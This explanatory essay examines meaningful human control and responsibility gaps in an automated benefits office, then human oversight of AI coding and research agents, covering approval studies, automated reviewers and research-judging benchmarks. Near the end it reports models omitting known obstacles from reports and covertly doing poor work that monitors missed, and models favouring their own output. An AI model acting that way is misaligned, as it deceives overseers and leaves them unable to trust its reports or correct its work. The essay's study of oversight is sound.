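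Neither condition requires Marta's involvement. A system can be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of designers, officials or legislators, even when it doesn't follow those of the person operating it. Such control doesn't guarantee good results either, since a city that wanted to drive poor people off its rolls could have a program that tracked this aim perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their conditions are necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

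*Reasons for meaningful human control* identifies an ambiguity in the tracking condition, which doesn't specify the kind of reasons a system should follow. In a benefits office, managers might be motivated by a savings target, while the reason that could justify a suspension is evidence of fraud, and a program might track either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) addresses another problem, that reasons can fail to single out one answer. When the evidence is middling and a suspension would make a family lose its home, sensible officers may disagree, leaving no single verdict for the program to track.

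When a system is opaque, tracking has an advantage over the older idea of control because people can test it from outside. The office could rerun old cases, changing only the number of moves, to see whether moving house pushes people above 80. But such tests cover only the features that somebody thinks to change, and people might not think to change the day of the week on which forms were submitted.

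If officials adopted this theory, "under human control" would no longer imply that a person could intervene in a given case. Most claimants would misunderstand such a large change to an ordinary expression. The office could avoid this by recording separately whether an officer had reviewed the case and had been able to check the grounds. With that record, the theory would do more to prevent errors than a rule that somebody must press a button, and it would give Pavel a better chance of finding the right person to complain about.

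### Blame and control as separate problems

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (Himmelreich and Köhler, 2022) sets out the standard argument for such a gap. People may develop a program carefully and test it diligently, and it may still cause a harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen. The program can't be responsible because it isn't a moral agent, and the people involved can't be responsible because they didn't have enough control over the outcome. Yet the harm seems different from one caused by an earthquake, because people built the program and benefit from it. The gap is especially troubling in public offices, since citizens of a democracy must be able to hold officials to account.

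Himmelreich and Köhler think that whether such gaps exist depends largely on how we define responsibility, particularly whether it requires control. They recommend choosing a definition by asking what responsibility is for. Responsibility helps settle what people deserve, keep a record of how they have acted, and give them an incentive to take care. These functions can conflict. Blaming Marta for every wrongful suspension might make other officers more careful, but she wouldn't deserve it.

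In the latest proposal, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and replaces it with two more precise ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a faulty distribution of control. Earlier, in *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) defined a control gap as a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have. For example, the fraud program in effect determines whether Pavel gets his money, but it doesn't understand what that means for him. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close such gaps: somehow turning artificial agents into moral agents, providing meaningful human control, making the systems safer through engineering, or relying on social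 control.

Two versions of Pavel's case show why the split is useful. In the first, an engineer at the software company discovered the problem with addresses and emailed a warning to the benefits office, but the office has deleted its emails and nobody can establish who read it. Somebody is probably to blame, and better records would have shown who. In the second, the records are complete and everybody followed the rules, but only the company could change how the program treated addresses, and only Marta had to answer for the suspensions. An inquiry would find nobody to blame, and the city ought to change Marta's job to give her some of that power. If the city called both cases a "responsibility gap", it might spend a year looking for a culprit in the second instead of making that change.

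This change should disrupt little, since "responsibility gap" is a philosopher's term that benefits offices and claimants hardly use. But it might make it harder to describe the situation the original concept covered, in which nobody is to blame, however much we find out. If control was also sensibly distributed, neither new concept fits, and we would have to call the harm an accident. That may be the right word, but we would need to argue for it. The split may also leave out other duties. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems, including the loss of accountability to the public. If Marta can't tell Pavel why the city stopped his payments, she has failed to give him something he is owed, even if nobody is to blame and nobody's powers need to change. So the two concepts guide repairs better than the old one did,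 but they don't cover everything that opacity takes away.

### When the officer could not object

Marta approved the suspension, so she is the easiest person to blame. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that in some AI cases, nobody's role makes them a natural candidate for responsibility. An overseer is at risk of blame because her role always makes her a natural candidate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who absorb the blame for systems they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

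The principle that "ought" implies "can" is a good reason not to blame Marta, but a poor reason to drop the standard of oversight. She had no information that counted against the recommendation and no time to look for any, so she could have rejected it only by guessing. The office, however, could have complied by not using the program until it had an overseer who could do the work.

Marta may have been at fault earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do. If Marta had seen dozens of her suspensions reversed on appeal and told nobody, she would bear some of the blame for the next one. If she had written to her manager twice to say that seven minutes was too little, the manager would be responsible. The duty has limits, because a junior officer can't commission tests and may lose her job if she refuses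 to approve anything.

Gong (2025) proposes a more general rule, assigning responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the later situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Executives who sold the program without testing it on people who move often would meet both conditions. The head of the benefits office might meet only the first, because she chose the program and set the workload but may have expected no promotion or bonus from the savings. Excusing her for that reason would be odd, since public officials are supposed to act without personal gain. For public bodies, it seems better to ask who removed the overseer's control and whether they could have foreseen the result.

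Pavel needn't wait for an answer. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. The city can repay his benefits and cover his rent arrears without proving that anybody deserves blame. But if money were the only consequence, managers would have little reason to change Marta's workload, because the city would pay. One remedy is to have a senior official sign a statement before the program starts that the overseers have the time and information to reject a bad recommendation, and attach the test results to it.

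Pavel's file should read "approved after four minutes, grounds for the score not available". The words "reviewed by an officer" would mislead the tribunal that hears his appeal, just as the clinic's signatures would mislead a judge.

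## Human oversight of AI agents that write code and do research

Marta had too little time for each benefits case, but she did see every one. People who supervise AI agents often can't look at all the work they are responsible for. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or starting experiments, and it can work much faster than anyone can read.

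Suppose Leila maintains the ordering software for a chain of pharmacies, and her AI agents make 200 changes to it a day, each about 150 lines long. If she reads 500 lines an hour, she needs 60 hours to read one day's changes. She could understand almost any single change, so her main obstacle is volume, though complexity may add to it. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that if models come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, it could become very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as people intend. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 per cent in October 2024, and that human developers review the code AI generates.

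### From approving commands to stepping in

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action unless they had changed the settings, as many had. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were actively monitoring the agent, and concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

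The Decoder was more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still leave 91 turns in 100 alone. Of the interruptions Anthropic examined, about a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Involvement probably falls partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic accepts that it may not stop at the right moments.

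Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure measures how much the agents depend on people, not how closely people check them. For example, an engineer who types "use the other database" has steered a change, perhaps without reading any of the code.

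Leila might set goals in the morning, let the agents work, and read 20 of the day's 200 changes, chosen at random. If 20 of the 200 are badly wrong, she has about an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, so she will soon notice a problem. If only 2 are wrong, her chance is about 19 per cent. At 2 bad changes a day, she would almost certainly come across one within 20 working days, but by then the agents would have made about 40. Sampling can show whether agents are generally careless, but it is likely to miss a rare error, such as a change that orders the wrong strength of a medicine.

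### When a model does the approving

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which another model handles routine approvals. That model blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

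Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code because it thought people had largely stopped checking commands before approving them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode stopped 937 (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

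A person reviewing the commands that the automated check let through would have added very little, because the testers caught only 6 of those 116. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Leila has. She might well stop more than 13.6 per cent, though she would have to be much more careful than the testers to match the automated check.

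The programmer Simon Willison agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that auto mode would still let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is usually short and comes before the work, when the user knows what she wants but may not know what a particular command does. Moving human attention from commands to plans therefore looks like an improvement, although some users may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the rejected plans were bad.

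### Oversight in two company documents

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave towards the people supervising them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train Claude. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep its work legible to people.

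OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models should use good judgment where their instructions run out while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the additions, including explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, clearer rules on authorisation, and principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may assume they still want the predictable hours they mentioned earlier, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

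In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version philosophically similar to the old one. Before the change, OpenAI explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity autonomously. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

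In both documents, oversight means roughly that people can direct, correct and stop a model without interference from it. Neither document requires people to understand what they approve. Both are instructions for models, so Leila breaks no rule in them if she approves a plan she hasn't read. Legible work and visible assumptions give her a chance to understand the plan, but only if her employer allows her time to read it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, where it applies, at least requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations.

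### Judging research proposals

A company with too much work to check could also ask a model to judge it. This is most promising where someone can easily verify the answer, with machine-checked proofs as the extreme case. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate safety research tasks with numerical, easily verified results even to AI they don't trust, but must still decide which numbers are worth improving and why. Models can be good judges in such areas. *TasteVal* (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to human experts and to Claude Opus 5.5, which had to choose the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts.

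Much of the research that matters for safety has no numerical measure of success. For example, no experiment run this year can fully establish whether a proposal to reduce a risk from AI systems that do not exist yet is a good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals the way experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements one-on-one and revised their scores. The final test used only pairs of proposals that one researcher had, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, a model had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher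 on 60 per cent of pairs. Other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person would have agreed on an estimated 77 per cent.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and nearly all the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that showing the same two proposals in the opposite order moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

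Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that with a shortcut removed from the test, scores fall over time, especially for OpenAI's models, until they drop below chance. A model that really is below chance tends to prefer what the experts reject, and Mowshowitz suggests that this may reflect a different philosophy of research.

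The models could conceivably be right and the experts wrong. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and the filtering, so the 77 per cent figure describes the clearest cases. Before the discussion, they had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But a company that wants to let a model choose its research needs some positive reason to trust the model's choices, and agreement with experts was the obvious candidate.

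*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, made up of 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with reviewers' ratings of soundness. A test of that size can measure a model's accuracy to within about three percentage points, although soundness is only part of what makes a proposal worth pursuing.

Both proposals in each *TASTE* pair were written by machines, so the test can't show whether models favour machine-written work over human work. Other evidence suggests that they do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let such a model choose between its staff's ideas and an agent's would get a biased answer.

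### Oversight that no person carries out

Suppose Leila's company automates the whole process. One model writes the changes, another reviews them and a third picks the next project, but the company still tells the pharmacies that its software is "under human oversight".

Changing the meaning of oversight would affect more than the wording of contracts. A pharmacist who hears that software has human oversight will infer that somebody examined it and could explain its orders. If a wrong delivery harms a patient, investigators will ask who approved the change, and the company will probably name Leila, who never saw it. Code review would also suffer as a form of training. Programmers learn how a system fits together by reviewing colleagues' work, and junior engineers learn much of their trade from the comments. If models take over the reviewing, a company will need another way to train the people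 who supervise those models.

If the log marks every change as "approved", nobody can tell the 20 changes Leila read from the 180 she didn't. She also understands the software less well over time. She now contributes most by rejecting bad plans, which she can do because she spent years reading the code they would change. After two years of reading very little of it, she may still reject plans while understanding less and less about what is wrong with them.

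An automated reviewer's approval can also be weaker evidence than it seems that a change is correct. Suppose the instructions say to order "14 days of stock". The pharmacies meant days they are open, but the model that writes the change interprets the phrase as calendar days. A reviewing model from the same company, with much the same training, is likely to make the same mistake and approve the change. Leila would then see two approvals based on the same misreading.

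Automated oversight should be judged by whether it still catches errors and keeps somebody answerable. The evidence from Claude Code suggests that a model catches recognisably dangerous commands much better than tired people do, so requiring human approval there simply because it is human would make users less safe. There is no comparable evidence that models can judge whether research is worth doing. There is also some evidence against relying on them to notice bad work that looks acceptable. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had missed most cases in which one of its models covertly did poor work.

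No accountability transfers to the reviewing model, because Leila's company can't discipline it in any way that would satisfy an injured patient. The people who chose the arrangement have to answer for it, so they need to know what they chose. "Automated checking" is an accurate description that tells customers to ask how well the checks work, which they would have no reason to do if the arrangement were called human oversight.

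### Running a hospital without reading the files

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that supervisors of large organisations have never read everything either. The director of a hospital with 3,000 staff hasn't seen most of its patient records and couldn't follow many of them. She sets priorities, appoints people, reads summaries, listens to complaints and orders an audit when the numbers look odd. Nobody thinks she has abandoned her duty of oversight by not approving each injection.

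This is a good argument against requiring Leila to read every line, and it supports treating goal-setting and sampling as real oversight. In some respects she is better placed than the director, because she can do three things that employees would object to: give an agent the same task a hundred times to see how often it fails, slip faulty changes into the reviewing model's queue, and keep a complete log of what each agent did.

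The comparison fails because when an agent makes a change that nobody reads, there may be no one who understands it. The director can't assess a heart operation, but other surgeons can, and the staff together understand the hospital's work even though no one understands all of it. The agent can give an explanation on request, but Leila then has to check that too.

Employees trained in different places have different blind spots, and some will complain when they see something wrong, whereas runs of one model largely share their blind spots. A nurse also knows that she may lose her licence if she falsifies a chart, a deterrent that does not apply to an agent.

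The director also depends on honest reports, and so would Leila. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Human staff leave things out too, often to protect themselves, so hospitals have learned to compare reports with death rates, stock levels and what patients say. Leila could compare the agents' reports with what the pharmacies received, but she would find out about a wrong order only after the delivery, which is early enough for shampoo but may be too late for insulin.

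Her company could restore some of the missing understanding by assigning every part of the software to an engineer who must be able to explain it without an agent's help. If one engineer can read 20 changes a day, the company would need nine more people like Leila to keep up, or it would have to make fewer changes. It might reasonably pay for this only in the parts of the software that handle prescription medicines.
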